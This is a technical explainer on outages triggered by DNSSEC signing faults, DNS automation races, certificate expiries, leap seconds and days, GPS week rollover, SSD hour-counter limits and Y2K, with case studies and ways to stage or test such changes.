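If resolvers accepted unsigned answers without proof that the domain was unsigned, an attacker could forge a reply and pretend that the domain had never had signatures. The .de zone therefore has to prove that it holds no key for amazon.de, which it does with signed records called NSEC3. When the signatures on those records were invalid, resolvers could not trust the proof and rejected the domain.

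The bad signature that Lind published probably explains why fewer than a third of the unsigned domains worked, even though a third of the signatures were valid. It belongs to the NSEC3 record for .de itself, which is normally part of the proof for every unsigned domain in the zone. While that signature was bad, valid signatures on other records were not enough to complete the proof.

Some signatures also changed from minute to minute. The zone's header record contains a serial number, so DENIC's system signed it again after every update, and whether the new signature was valid depended on which module produced it. heise online saw valid and invalid headers alternate in archived records from the six .de servers and at first took this for a series of attempted repairs. Its *DNS problems with .de domains* (2026), written after DENIC's first explanation, compares the changing results to gambling.

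### How resolvers softened the outage

Cached answers delayed the failure for many users. The records Lind examined had a TTL of two hours, and when he wrote his message, google.de and heise.de still worked while bahn.de and telekom.de did not. Lind expected more domains to fail as cached records expired. At Cloudflare's public resolver, errors jumped at about 19:30 and then rose steadily for three hours. Part of the rise came from devices repeating failed lookups, often three times or more, so the error count overstated the number of people affected.

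Successful answers stayed fairly stable because Cloudflare's resolver kept using records after they had expired. Lawrence, Kumari and Sood (2020) standardised this practice in *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* for when a resolver cannot get a fresh answer. They suggest keeping expired records for one to three days and telling users' devices to ask again after 30 seconds. The network company Akamai had been serving expired records since 2011. The practice helps only with names that someone has recently looked up through the same resolver, and the old address may now belong to someone else.

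Resolver operators could also stop checking signatures for .de, an exception that Ebersman and colleagues call a negative trust anchor. They require a person to make the decision, because software cannot distinguish a mistake from an attack. Trained staff should confirm that the cause is a mistake and try to reach the domain's owner. The exception should cover only the broken zone and expire within a week. While it lasts, forged answers for that zone can get through. Cloudflare's engineers accepted this risk because the fault was public and affected every validating resolver.

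Cloudflare made its exception at 22:17 UTC, almost three hours after the outage began. DENIC says it had begun distributing a correct zone at 22:08. The exception therefore shortened the outage for Cloudflare's users by less than its designers might have hoped, though DENIC did not fully restore normal service until 23:15. Neuteboom and colleagues report that operators elsewhere applied exceptions within an hour. They also found that their resolver had returned the wrong error code, which suggested a connection failure instead of bad signatures.

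DENIC recovered by signing with the old key again. This worked quickly because a rollover keeps both public keys in the zone for a while, and the old key was still published. If the fault had appeared after step 4, resolvers would have had to fetch the old key again before they could accept its signatures.

### An empty record at Amazon

DENIC's answers were visibly broken, so resolvers could fall back on older ones. Resolvers have no reason to do this when an answer is wrong but well formed, as happened on the night of 19 October 2025 with DynamoDB, a database service that many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on.

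DynamoDB runs a large and changing collection of load balancers, which spread requests over its servers, and it uses DNS to direct customers to them. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), two programs keep the DNS records current. The Planner regularly writes a plan listing the load balancers each address should use, and the Enactor puts the plans into effect. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate data centre zones, so updates continue if one fails.

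The failure needed an unusual coincidence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it. It then met long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached the main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check had been correct at the start, but it did not repeat the check before writing.
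4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was by now in use.

The deletion removed every network address from the region's main DynamoDB record. It also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS within 50 minutes and manually restored the records by 2:25 a.m. Customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as cached answers expired.

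Serving stale answers could not have helped. Lawrence and colleagues require a resolver to replace its stored data with a valid "no such name" or empty answer, because the resolver cannot determine whether the owner removed a record deliberately.

The defect had been in the system before that night. As with DENIC's defect, a single copy could not have triggered it, because one Enactor working alone would have had no newer plan to overwrite. AWS has not said why the first Enactor was so slow. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the cloud specialist Yan Cui, who calls DNS the first symptom and the race between the programs the root cause. That is fair, but DNS explains why the harm was so abrupt. One record served a whole region, and emptying it cut off new connections at once.

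The effects also continued after the repair. Amazon's system for managing its physical servers depended on DynamoDB, and a backlog of work overwhelmed that system when the database came back. Customers had trouble starting new virtual machines until 1:50 in the afternoon. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans.

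### Lowering the TTL before a change

Mockapetris advised administrators in 1987 to reduce a record's TTL before a planned change and to raise it again afterwards. The reduction must come at least one old TTL before the change. If a record has a TTL of 24 hours and the administrator lowers it to five minutes on Monday at noon, some resolvers will keep a copy with the old TTL until Tuesday at noon. An address change made after that will reach every compliant resolver within five minutes.

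| | TTL of 24 hours | TTL of 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Caches that fetch a change within 5 minutes | about 0.35% | all |
| Longest a wrong answer survives the repair | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Daily lookups per cache for a name in constant use | 1 | 288 |
| Caches whose copy expires during a one-hour failure of the authoritative servers | about 4% | all |

With the short TTL, engineers can test a change by watching it for five minutes, and can undo it almost as fast as it spread. However, a bad record also reaches every user within those five minutes. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for a planned move, when engineers are watching and have the old address ready. The University of Wisconsin–Madison notes that administrators often lower TTLs before moving web or mail servers, which puts more load on the authoritative servers.

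Keeping the TTL low all the time is harder to justify. APNIC's *How to choose DNS TTL values* (2019) reports that after Uruguay's .uy domain raised the TTL of its name server records from five minutes to a day, the median response time fell from 28 to 8 milliseconds and the 75th percentile fell from 183 to 21. A short TTL also removes the protection that cached answers give when the authoritative servers fail, and it would have made the .de failures increase faster.

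*Decoupling DNS Update Timing from TTL Values* (2024) illustrates the dilemma with a domain whose administrator publishes a wrong address with a TTL of 12 hours, so resolvers keep the error for that long. A successor then cuts the TTL to two minutes, which leaves resolvers with cached answers for only that long if the domain's name servers fail. The paper proposes making the speed of updates independent of how long resolvers may keep an answer.

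## Certificate expiry

All copies of a digital certificate expire at the same second because the certificate has a fixed expiry time, whereas cached copies of a DNS record expire at different times.

### What a certificate does

A browser that connects to a bank's website needs evidence that it has reached the bank. The server sends a certificate, a small file that contains the site's name, a public key, a start date and an end date, and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, or issuer. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of root certificates from the issuers they trust. Roots sign intermediate certificates, and intermediates sign the certificates of individual servers, in a chain much like DNSSEC's. Each certificate has its own end date. Roots last about 8 to 25 years under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that a voluntary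 group of issuers and browser makers sets for public websites.

Certificates have end dates because the facts in them go out of date. A domain may change hands, or a thief may copy the private key. An issuer can revoke a certificate early, but then every client (the browser or program that opens the connection) has to find out. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that the services that distribute this information are too slow and patchy to protect users. A client needs only a clock to enforce an end date. The Forum calls this enforcement "incredibly reliable", but clients reject an expired certificate just as reliably when its legitimate owner forgot to renew it.

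Once a certificate expires, most clients refuse the connection. A browser shows a warning page that a person can sometimes click past. When one program connects to another, usually nobody is there to click, so the connection fails.

### Why a rollout cannot reveal the problem

If a company tests a one-year certificate on 1% of its servers for an hour, it won't see the failure that expiry causes, because the failure starts only when the certificate expires and no metric drifts beforehand. Rolling back at that point doesn't help, because the previous certificate expired even earlier.

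Unlike most dormant faults, an expiring certificate has a trigger date that engineers can read in the file. A short program can list the expiry dates of all the certificates a company knows about. Problems come from certificates the company has forgotten or that a supplier embedded in a product.

The repair for an expired certificate depends on where the certificate is. A company can replace one on its own server within minutes. An expired intermediate or root certificate affects thousands of organisations. Some must change the certificates their servers send, and others must change the certificates their clients trust. Replacing a certificate inside a device requires a software update, and if the device uses that same certificate to reach the update service, it may never receive the replacement.

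### Ericsson and O2, December 2018

At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile operator O2 to track phones as they move around the network. The software failed, and the outage affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers for almost 23 hours, according to the British regulator Ofcom's decision on the case, *O2 network outage* (2019).

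O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours because the cause was unusual. O2 then restored services in phases to avoid overloading the network. 2G and 3G data returned by 21:30, and 4G returned at 03:12 the next morning.

Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the program, so O2 could not swap it as a separate file. O2's acceptance tests did not look for hardcoded certificates, and nobody had told O2 about this one. Ofcom therefore found no breach and concluded that further precautions would not have been feasible. That seems fair to O2, but Ericsson could probably have found the fault by running the software with the clock set forward.

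The expiry also disrupted other operators on the same date, in an estimated 11 countries according to Tech Monitor (2018). Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018) lists SoftBank in Japan as one of them. Ericsson traced the fault to two versions of the software.

### The Let's Encrypt root, September 2021

Let's Encrypt issues free certificates to websites. When it was new, older devices did not trust its root, ISRG Root X1, so an established issuer, IdenTrust, vouched for it with a root those devices already trusted, DST Root CA X3. This is called a cross-signature. Let's Encrypt's *Production Chain Changes* gives the last second of the older root's validity as 14:01:15 UTC on 30 September 2021.

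The first failures came a day earlier, when an old version of an intermediate certificate named R3 expired. *Lessons From An Internet Outage* (2021), by the website-monitoring company Catchpoint, describes a "tsunami of alerts" at 19:21:40 UTC on 29 September. Scott Helme, who wrote a post-mortem, blames administrators who treated the intermediate as a fixed part of their configuration and renewed their own certificates without replacing it. Most seem to have fixed this by renewing again and installing the whole bundle, and so many did it at once that Let's Encrypt temporarily issued certificates more slowly.

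When the root expired the next day, Firefox versions from before November 2016 could no longer verify these sites, because they lacked the new root and Firefox enforces roots' end dates. Old Android phones ignore them, so Let's Encrypt had obtained a new cross-signature that outlived the old root to keep those phones working.

That measure broke other software. *Usability Notes on Let's Encrypt's Primary Root Certificate Migration* (2021), published by the Linux distribution AOSC, warned that programs using older versions of OpenSSL and GnuTLS, two common encryption libraries, could not reach the affected sites. OpenSSL 1.0.2 followed the server's certificate chain to the expired root and rejected it, even if the library also trusted the new root.

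AOSC worked around the problem by removing the old root from its users' systems in an update dated 7 September, so its users stopped relying on the root three weeks before everyone else. Removing a root early is one of the few ways to test an expiry on a small share of clients first. A company can stop trusting the old root on 1% of its clients, find out what still depends on it, and restore it if something breaks.

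Let's Encrypt had published its plans well in advance, but people don't always act on a public date. The day before the root expired, Beurdouche (2021) told fellow Mozilla developers in *Expiration of IdenTrust "DST Root CA X3"* that his team had noticed "quite recently".

### Chromecast, March 2025

A Chromecast plugs into a television and plays video that the owner picks on a phone. On 9 March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and the related Chromecast Audio stopped working with Google's apps, which reported an "untrusted device". Each device uses a certificate to prove that it is genuine. *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (Android Authority, 2025) credits a Reddit user with tracing the failure to an expired intermediate certificate, which is needed to verify the device's own. The intermediate certificate had been valid for ten years, according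 to *Chromecast chaos* (Cluley, 2025).

The devices still worked, and unofficial apps such as VLC could still use them. Google could either change its own apps or replace the certificates, as Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could Be Days To Weeks Away* explains. It did both. It began sending out new firmware on 13 March and announced on 17 March that it had fixed the disruption (Google, 2025).

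Many owners had meanwhile tried a factory reset, the usual fix for a faulty device. They then could not set the device up again until they got a new version of the Google Home app, which reached all users on 20 March. Google had advised against resetting since its first post.

Google's updates did not name the cause, but the repair supports the outsiders' explanation. CyberInsider reports that the only significant change in the new firmware was a replacement certificate, which expires in 2045. Google could repair the devices because they could still download firmware, but only those that were switched on and online received the fix.

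### Secure Boot, 2026

Microsoft faced the same problem on a far larger scale and had a gentler failure available. Secure Boot is a check that a PC's firmware, the software built into its hardware, makes before Windows starts. The firmware refuses to run start-up software unless it has a signature from a certificate the firmware trusts, which keeps out malicious programs that load before Windows does. PCs had relied on the same Microsoft certificates since 2011. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), they expired on three dates:

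| Expired in 2026 | What the certificate signs |
|---|---|
| 24 June | Updates to the PC's lists of trusted and banned start-up software |
| 27 June | Start-up software from other companies |
| 19 October | The Windows boot loader, which starts Windows |

A PC that missed the 2023 replacement certificates would still start normally. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that the PC would also still install ordinary Windows updates, but would get no new protections for the start-up process, such as fixes for newly discovered flaws.

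This works because the firmware accepts an old signature without enforcing the certificate's end date. After that date, Microsoft can't sign new software with the certificate, but software it has already signed keeps running. Ignoring the date makes sense while a PC is starting, because its clock may be wrong after a flat battery, and if it failed to start, its owner would have no easy way to download a fix.

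A PC in what Microsoft calls a "degraded security state" works as it did before the certificates expired, so people don't notice the problem and aren't forced to act as they would be in an outage. iTnews' *Windows Secure Boot certificates expire in June, Microsoft warns* reports that Microsoft planned to add status messages to the Windows Security app, and that newer operating systems or hardware might eventually fail to load on such a PC.

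Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) predicted that most PCs would start as usual on 19 October. Five days later, Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported that PCs without the new certificates were still starting but no longer receiving start-up patches. PCs are designed to keep starting after the certificates expire, so the lack of visible failures in October is little evidence that the replacements reached everyone. The harm would come later, when attackers use a flaw that Microsoft cannot fix on PCs without the new certificates.

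The next set of Microsoft certificates to expire could do more immediate damage. PCs use them to confirm that they are connecting to the real Windows Update servers, and they expire on 17 May and 19 June 2027, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026). Most PCs will get replacements through monthly updates. Pogorelec (2026) warns in *Windows PCs missing key updates could lose security fixes in 2027* that the others could lose access to Windows Update, which would have delivered the replacements.

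### Shorter lifetimes

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum life of a public website's certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47. Twenty-five issuers and all four browser makers that voted supported the change, and five issuers abstained. The figures in the last three columns of the table are for a site that renews its certificate after two thirds of the certificate's life.

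| Issued from | Maximum life | Renewal on day | Days left at renewal | Renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 265 | 133 | 1.4 |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 133 | 67 | 2.7 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 67 | 33 | 5.5 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 31 | 16 | 11.6 |

Issuers stay a day below each limit, and DigiCert has set maximum lifetimes of 199, 99 and 46 days. The Forum recommends this because, under its rules, any extra fraction of a day, even a leap second, counts as a whole day. Errors in date arithmetic have broken certificates before, as in the 2012 leap-day failure of Microsoft's Azure cloud.

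The Forum argues for shorter certificates mainly on security grounds. Shorter lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen key, or a former owner can impersonate a domain, even if the certificate is not revoked. They also let the web abandon a weak encryption method faster. CA/Browser Forum (2019), an earlier proposal for yearly renewal, added that some issuers had backdated certificates to avoid new rules, and that shorter lifetimes make this less worthwhile.

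Shorter lifetimes should also prevent some outages by encouraging operators to automate renewal, though the Forum mentions automation only as a side benefit and calls it "not a panacea". People forget a task they do once a year, and the person who did it last time may have left. Monthly renewal is worth automating, and a fault in the automation shows up within weeks.

Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates, renews each one two-thirds of the way through its lifetime, and misses one renewal in 200. It will miss about 7 a year with 398-day certificates and 58 with 47-day ones. To keep the number at 7, it could miss only about one in 1,700, which software can manage but staff using a shared calendar probably can't. Taiwan's TWCA, one of the issuers that abstained, called the final step from 100 days to 47 too drastic. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA's fear that some sites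 would give up encryption, since browsers warn more prominently about an expired certificate than about having none. That is a real risk for small sites, although they have until 2029 to automate.

More importantly, the rule covers only certificates for servers on the public internet, not those inside phone network software, Chromecasts or PC firmware. Let's Encrypt's website certificates already lasted only 90 days in 2021, and the trouble came from certificates higher in the chain, which the 47-day limit does not cover. Shortening lifetimes is probably worth doing, but it would have prevented none of the four cases above.

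### Renewing early, with a random spread

Suppose the company with 1,000 certificates moves to 47-day ones and issues them all on the same day. If its software renewed every certificate exactly at the two-thirds point, all 1,000 requests would reach the issuer together. Instead, the software picks a random moment for each one in the 4.7 days before that point:

renewal day = (2/3 × 47) − (u × 4.7), with u a random number between 0 and 1.

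Renewals then fall between day 26.6 and day 31.3, at about 213 a day, and each certificate has 15.7 to 20.4 days left when it is renewed. If the new certificates have a fault, such as a missing intermediate, about nine sites will be affected after the first hour. The old certificates are still valid, so engineers can put them back. Renewing early and at staggered times gives the company a canary group and a working rollback, neither of which it would have at expiry.

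The slack also covers failures at the issuer. If the issuer is down for three days, the software keeps retrying and no certificate expires. If the company instead renewed each certificate one day before it expired, with renewals spread evenly over the cycle, the certificates due for renewal in the first two days of the outage would expire before it ended. That is 2/46 of the certificates, or about 43 sites.

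Monitoring also becomes simpler, because a certificate that renews on time never has fewer than 15.7 days left. The company can set an alarm at 12 days and expect almost no false alarms. When the alarm sounds, renewal has been failing for more than three days, and people have 12 days left to fix it. The alarm should check the certificate that the server sends, because renewal software can fetch a new file that the server never loads.

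More frequent renewal makes a site depend more on its issuer and on DNS. From 2029, an issuer may reuse a proof of domain control for only 10 days, so every monthly renewal will need a fresh check, and a long DNS fault could block it. Sixteen days of slack before expiry also doesn't help when an issuer discovers its own mistake, because the rules require it to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours. Issuers must now keep a plan for revoking certificates in bulk and test it every year. A customer can prepare by testing whether it can replace all its certificates in a day, preferably with a second issuer ready in case the first is overwhelmed.

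## Leap seconds, leap days and counters that overflow

A calendar bug causes failures on a fixed date, as an expiring certificate does, but usually nobody has recorded the date because nobody knows about the bug.

Computers set their clocks from time servers on the network and typically agree to within a small fraction of a second, so they all reach a given date almost at once. In the shop's release, each of the 10,000 requests was a separate chance for the fault to appear. But if a new version fails only on 29 February, a canary release in June will pass whether it runs on one server or a thousand. A day picked at random has a 1 in 1,461 chance of being a leap day, however many machines are tested.

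### What a leap second does to a computer

The world sets its clocks by Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which runs at the steady rate of atomic clocks. The Earth's rotation is less regular, so the two drift apart. Since 1972, timekeepers have occasionally added a second to UTC to keep the gap under 0.9 seconds. Dickinson (2026), in *The Leap Second is History. Long Live the 'Leap Hour'*, counts 27 of these leap seconds, the last at the end of 31 December 2016.

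A leap second adds 23:59:60 to official time, between 23:59:59 and midnight. Most computers can't represent 23:59:60 because they count the seconds since the start of 1970 and assume that every day has 86,400 of them. A table in APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* shows that in 2016 the system clock ran through second number 1,483,228,799 twice. Any program that read the clock just before and just after it jumped back would have found that time had gone backwards.

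The leap second of 30 June 2012 triggered a fault in Linux, the operating system on most internet servers. The kernel, the core of the system, set its main clock back by a second but did not update a copy that its timers used, so the timers were a second ahead. Many programs pause by asking the kernel to wake them at a set time, often a fraction of a second away. These short waits now ended immediately. The programs had nothing to do yet, so they kept asking to wait again until the processor was fully busy.

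Dickinson lists Reddit, LinkedIn and the airline Qantas among the organisations affected. 许 (2026), in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*, reports that the disruption to Qantas's booking system stranded passengers. The loops continued after the extra second, and administrators had to restart their machines or set each clock to the time it already showed, which made the kernel refresh the timers' copy of the time. The previous leap second was at the end of 2008, so kernel code written since then had never run through a real one.

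Cloudflare hit a different fault at the next New Year's leap second. Its DNS software times each internal resolver's answers and favours the faster resolvers. Graham-Cumming explains in *How and why the leap second affected Cloudflare DNS* that the code subtracted the start time from the finish time and assumed the result could never be negative. If a lookup began 2 milliseconds before the clock went back one second and took 5 milliseconds, the software would have recorded a duration of −0.995 seconds. It averaged many measurements, and a few like this one made the average negative. It then passed the average to a random-number function that accepts only positive numbers, and the lookup failed.

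The fault affected only customers with one type of DNS record, and only a small number of machines across 102 data centres. At its peak, it affected about 0.2% of DNS queries to Cloudflare. A canary group could easily have missed it even on the night of the leap second, since a machine had to be handling very fast lookups at the moment of the jump.

A repeated second caused nearly seven hours of errors. Engineers confirmed the problem at 00:34 UTC, tested the repair on one canary machine at 00:55 and on a canary data centre at 01:03, and then deployed it everywhere. The last errors ended at 06:45. The canaries worked well for testing the repair because the fault was already active, so engineers could see the errors stop on the repaired machines.

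### Smearing the second

Google and Amazon avoid the jump by spreading the extra second over many hours, a method that engineers call leap smearing. In a common version, the company's time servers run slightly slow from noon before the leap second until noon after it. Each second on the smeared clock lasts about 11.6 microseconds too long:

1 second ÷ 86,400 ≈ 0.0000116 seconds.

A leap smear changes a clock's speed by about as much as ordinary computer clocks drift anyway, so software can handle it. The clock never goes backwards, and the code that would have handled 23:59:60 never runs.

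Smearing also allows a staged rollout, unlike a leap second. Engineers can smear the clocks of a few test machines on any day, see what happens, and correct them afterwards.

A smeared clock is wrong for a whole day, by up to half a second at midnight, which is too much for some uses, such as ordering financial trades. Companies have also chosen different smearing periods, so their clocks disagree while the smear lasts. A computer that consults both smeared and ordinary time servers gets conflicting times and may switch between them.

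### The end of the leap second

In 2022 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where governments agree on measurement standards, decided to let UTC drift further from the Earth's rotation. Its *Resolution 4* set a deadline of "in, or before, 2035" for the change and asked for a detailed plan by 2026.

The conference met again in Versailles in October 2026 and brought the date forward to 20 May 2027. According to *第28回国際度量衡総会（CGPM）でうるう秒の実質的な廃⽌が決定* (2026), from Japan's national time institute, NICT, the permitted gap will then grow from 0.9 seconds to 3,600, so UTC will need no adjustment for at least several centuries. The International Telecommunication Union sets the present leap-second rule in a separate standard, which NICT expects it to revise.

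The conference changed the date because the Earth has been spinning faster. If that continues, timekeepers might have to remove a second from UTC, called a negative leap second, for the first time. Clocks would go straight from 23:59:58 to midnight, so the scheduled time of a job set for 23:59:59 would never occur. 许 reports an expert estimate that the chance of this happening by 2035 would reach 30%. BIPM's published minutes of a March 2026 committee meeting record that most governments' representatives wanted the change "as fast as possible" because of the risk.

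Leap seconds had caused outages even after two dozen had already taken place, and a negative one would have run code that no company has ever used in production, everywhere at once. Organisations that smear leap seconds could have handled it by running their clocks slightly fast instead of slow. Removing leap seconds protects the others too, including those that don't know they have a fault.

The decision to let UTC drift further from the Earth's rotation has its own delayed effects. Some radio stations broadcast the gap between the two in a code that covers only −0.9 to +0.9 seconds. They have until 2040 to update it, and some plan to stop sending the figure once it passes one second. Other software may contain an undocumented assumption that the gap is small. Because the gap widens slowly, such faults should appear one at a time over years, starting with small errors. Most people will barely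 be affected, since Dickinson points out that the drift over a lifetime is tiny compared with the hour that daylight saving moves the clock twice a year.

### Azure, 29 February 2012

Microsoft's cloud, then called Windows Azure, failed on a leap day because of an error in calculating a date. Azure runs customers' programs on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. When a virtual machine first starts, a small program inside it, the guest agent, creates a certificate so that the server can send it passwords and keys in encrypted form. The certificate lasts a year, and the agent calculated its end date by taking the current date and adding one to the year. This works on every day except 29 February, when it gives a date that does not exist.

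Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* sets out what followed from midnight UTC:

1. On each new virtual machine, the agent tried to create a certificate that ended on 29 February 2013. No such date exists, so the attempt failed and the agent shut down.
2. The physical server waited 25 minutes to hear from the agent, then restarted the virtual machine. It did this three times, which took 75 minutes.
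3. After the third failure, the server's software concluded that the hardware was broken, on the assumption that a software fault would have produced an error report.
4. The cluster's controller, which manages about 1,000 servers, took the server out of use and moved its virtual machines to healthy servers. Each had to start afresh there, so its agent failed again, and the controller began to condemn the healthy servers too.
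5. When the number of condemned servers reached a limit, the controller stopped all automatic repairs and updates in the cluster.

The limit in step 5 kept the cascade from taking down whole clusters. Microsoft had divided its data centres into clusters so that a fault in one would not reach the others, but every cluster reached midnight at the same time.

Existing virtual machines kept running because an agent needed a certificate only when it started, so the fault spread slowly in most clusters. It spread fastest where Microsoft was rolling out a new version of its management software, because the rollout restarted many machines. Alarms in those clusters stopped the update at 01:15 UTC, as a health gate should, but the old version had the same bug, so rolling back would not have fixed it. Developers found the cause at 02:38. At 02:55 Microsoft stopped customers from starting or changing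 programs in any cluster worldwide, which it had never done before.

Microsoft tested a corrected agent, installed it in one production cluster by 10:11 and then sent it to the rest. Most clusters were back to normal by 13:23. Seven were stuck partway through the earlier rollout, and engineers built a package for them that combined older software with a corrected agent. They tried the package on one server, where the virtual machines started and appeared healthy. An ordinary update would have taken many hours, so they installed the package on all the servers in the seven clusters at once.

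The package contained a networking component that didn't work with the older software. At 10:47, every virtual machine in the seven clusters lost its network connection, including those the leap-day bug hadn't affected. The test missed this because nobody checked whether the virtual machines could reach the network. The clusters were mostly working again by 16:00, but staff spent the rest of the day repairing servers by hand, and Microsoft declared the incident over at 10:15 UTC on 1 March, 34 hours after it began. Much of the harm came from a repair that skipped the stages of a normal release.

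### GPS week numbers

GPS satellites broadcast the time as a week number and the seconds elapsed in that week. The original signal stores the week number in 10 bits, so it runs from 0 to 1,023 and starts again about every 19.6 years. The count began on 6 January 1980 and returned to zero in August 1999 and April 2019. It will do so again in November 2038, ten months after the better-known 2038 overflow in computer clocks.

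Week 276 in a GPS signal could mean the week starting 21 April 1985, 5 December 2004 or 21 July 2024. Many manufacturers store a reference date in the receiver's software, often close to the build date, and the receiver uses the first matching week on or after it. A receiver with a reference date of 5 December 2004 works correctly through April 2019, but on 21 July 2024 its date jumps back to 5 December 2004.

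So a receiver can fail on a date that depends on its software and that only the manufacturer knows. Receivers with the same software still fail together, wherever they are. Many continue to give the correct position, which depends mainly on the time within the week, but report the wrong date to connected equipment.

Most GPS receivers worked normally when the week counter rolled over in April 2019. Manufacturers had known about the rollover for two decades, and the US government had told operators to check their equipment. New York City's private wireless network, which carried data for traffic signals and police number-plate readers, still failed and was down for more than a week. News reports from China described Boeing 787s that were grounded until engineers updated their systems. Newer GPS signals use 13 bits for the week number, which lengthens the cycle to 157 years, but older receivers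 can't use those signals.

### Drives that fail by the hour

Some counters start when a device is first switched on, so each device has its own deadline. In November 2019, the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned customers that certain solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, which is 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours, and that neither the drives nor their data could be recovered afterwards (HPE, 2019).

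HPE did not give a cause, but it was probably a counter overflow. A 16-bit counter of hours that allows negative numbers can go no higher than 32,767. One more hour turns it into −32,768, and software that expects a positive number may crash.

RAID protects data by spreading it over several drives, so that the contents of one failed drive, or sometimes two, can be rebuilt from the others. It relies on drives failing at different times. Suppose an array has eight drives, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing on any given day. When one fails, the chance that another fails within a day is about 7 in 50,000, so there is almost always time to rebuild. HPE warned that drives put into service together "will likely fail nearly simultaneously". If they do, the chance of another failure within a day is close to 1, and the array's data is lost.

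In February 2020 a supplier told HPE of a second defect, which destroyed drives at 40,000 hours. The hardware site ServeTheHome noted that even an array with a mixture of the affected models could fail if its drives had all been switched on together. BugZero, a database of product defects, lists an HPE notice about a third, unrelated fault at 70,000 hours.

A second server gives no more protection than a second drive if both servers are the same age. On 8 July 2022 the website Hacker News lost its main server to a disk failure, switched to its fallback server, and lost that as well. The Stack reported that the site had to be restored from backups, and that posts on the site and elsewhere blamed the 40,000-hour defect. That explanation is probably right, because the hosting company put the drives' running time at between 39,984 and 40,032 hours, and the two servers had gone into service together.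 A drive software update that fixed the defect had been available since 2020.

Unlike a calendar date, an hour counter lets a company build in an early warning. If it installs a few drives a month before the rest, they will reach any such limit a month earlier, and anyone still watching them years later will have time to act. Staggering the drives' ages within each array also separates the failures, so the array can rebuild between them. Once a manufacturer announces a limit, an administrator can read each drive's hours and work out when it will reach that limit. HPE calculated from shipping dates that most of the drives with the 40,000-hour defect could not fail before October 2020, which gave customers several months to update them.

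### Setting the clock forward

Engineers can look for date faults by setting a test system's clock to just before a date that might cause trouble and letting it run past. This would probably have caught Azure's bug, since any virtual machine created on the simulated 29 February would have failed to start. After the outage, Microsoft reviewed its code for similar mistakes and improved its tests and code-analysis tools for time-related bugs.

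These tests have to run on an isolated copy of the system, because a production server with the wrong date would write false times into real records. The clocks on all the machines in the copy must be changed together, but engineers can't change the clocks of outside services. If they set the copy's clocks forward by a year, most website certificates will appear to have expired, and connections will fail for a reason unrelated to the test. Engineers often respond by replacing the outside services with simple imitations, so the test can't find date faults in the real ones.

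Testing with a simulated clock also requires choosing the right dates. The end of February is an obvious choice, but Microsoft's Zune music players froze on 31 December 2008 because their software mishandled the 366th day of a year. A GPS receiver with a reference date in 2004 would pass a test set in April 2019, when the GPS week counter rolled over, but could still fail in 2023 or 2024, 1,024 weeks after its reference date.

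Moving the clock to the right date may not reproduce the trigger. For a leap second, the test must also give the kernel the advance notice that a time server would send, or the clock will pass midnight without a leap second. Even then, Cloudflare's fault would not have appeared on an idle machine, because no lookup would have been in progress.

Changing the date doesn't affect a drive's count of operating hours. The drive's own software keeps that count, so only the manufacturer can readily test the limit, by setting the count just below it and waiting an hour or two. The Linux kernel includes a similar test in every start. It counts clock ticks from startup, and on some systems a 32-bit counter that began at zero would overflow after 49.7 days, far longer than most bake times. The kernel's developers instead chose a starting value that makes the counter overflow after five minutes, so a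 program that mishandles the overflow will usually fail during its first test.

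## The year 2000, the year 2038 and judging prevention

In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing a calendar bug known as Y2K. Very little broke on 1 January 2000. Some people conclude that the repairs worked, others that most were unnecessary, and the question is still open. Some computer clocks will reach a similar limit in 2038.

### Two digits for the year

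Programmers in the 1960s left out the century when they stored a date, so 1965 became 65. Thomas (2017) argues in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that this was sensible at the time, because data was often stored on 80-column punched cards and storage was very expensive. Programmers rarely expected their programs to still be running in 2000.

The fault appears when a program compares or subtracts dates on either side of the century. In 1999, it calculates the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, it gets 00 − 65 = −65. A bank card that expires in 00 seems to have expired in 1900, and a list in date order puts January 2000 before December 1999. Some programs failed years early. In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman received an invitation to join an infant class because her records gave her year of birth as 88.

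The most thorough repair was to widen the year to four digits in every program, file and database. This removed the fault permanently, but it was expensive, and companies that exchanged data had to coordinate the change. Many companies replaced their old systems instead. They often added new features at the same time, ran late, and cut testing short to meet the deadline.

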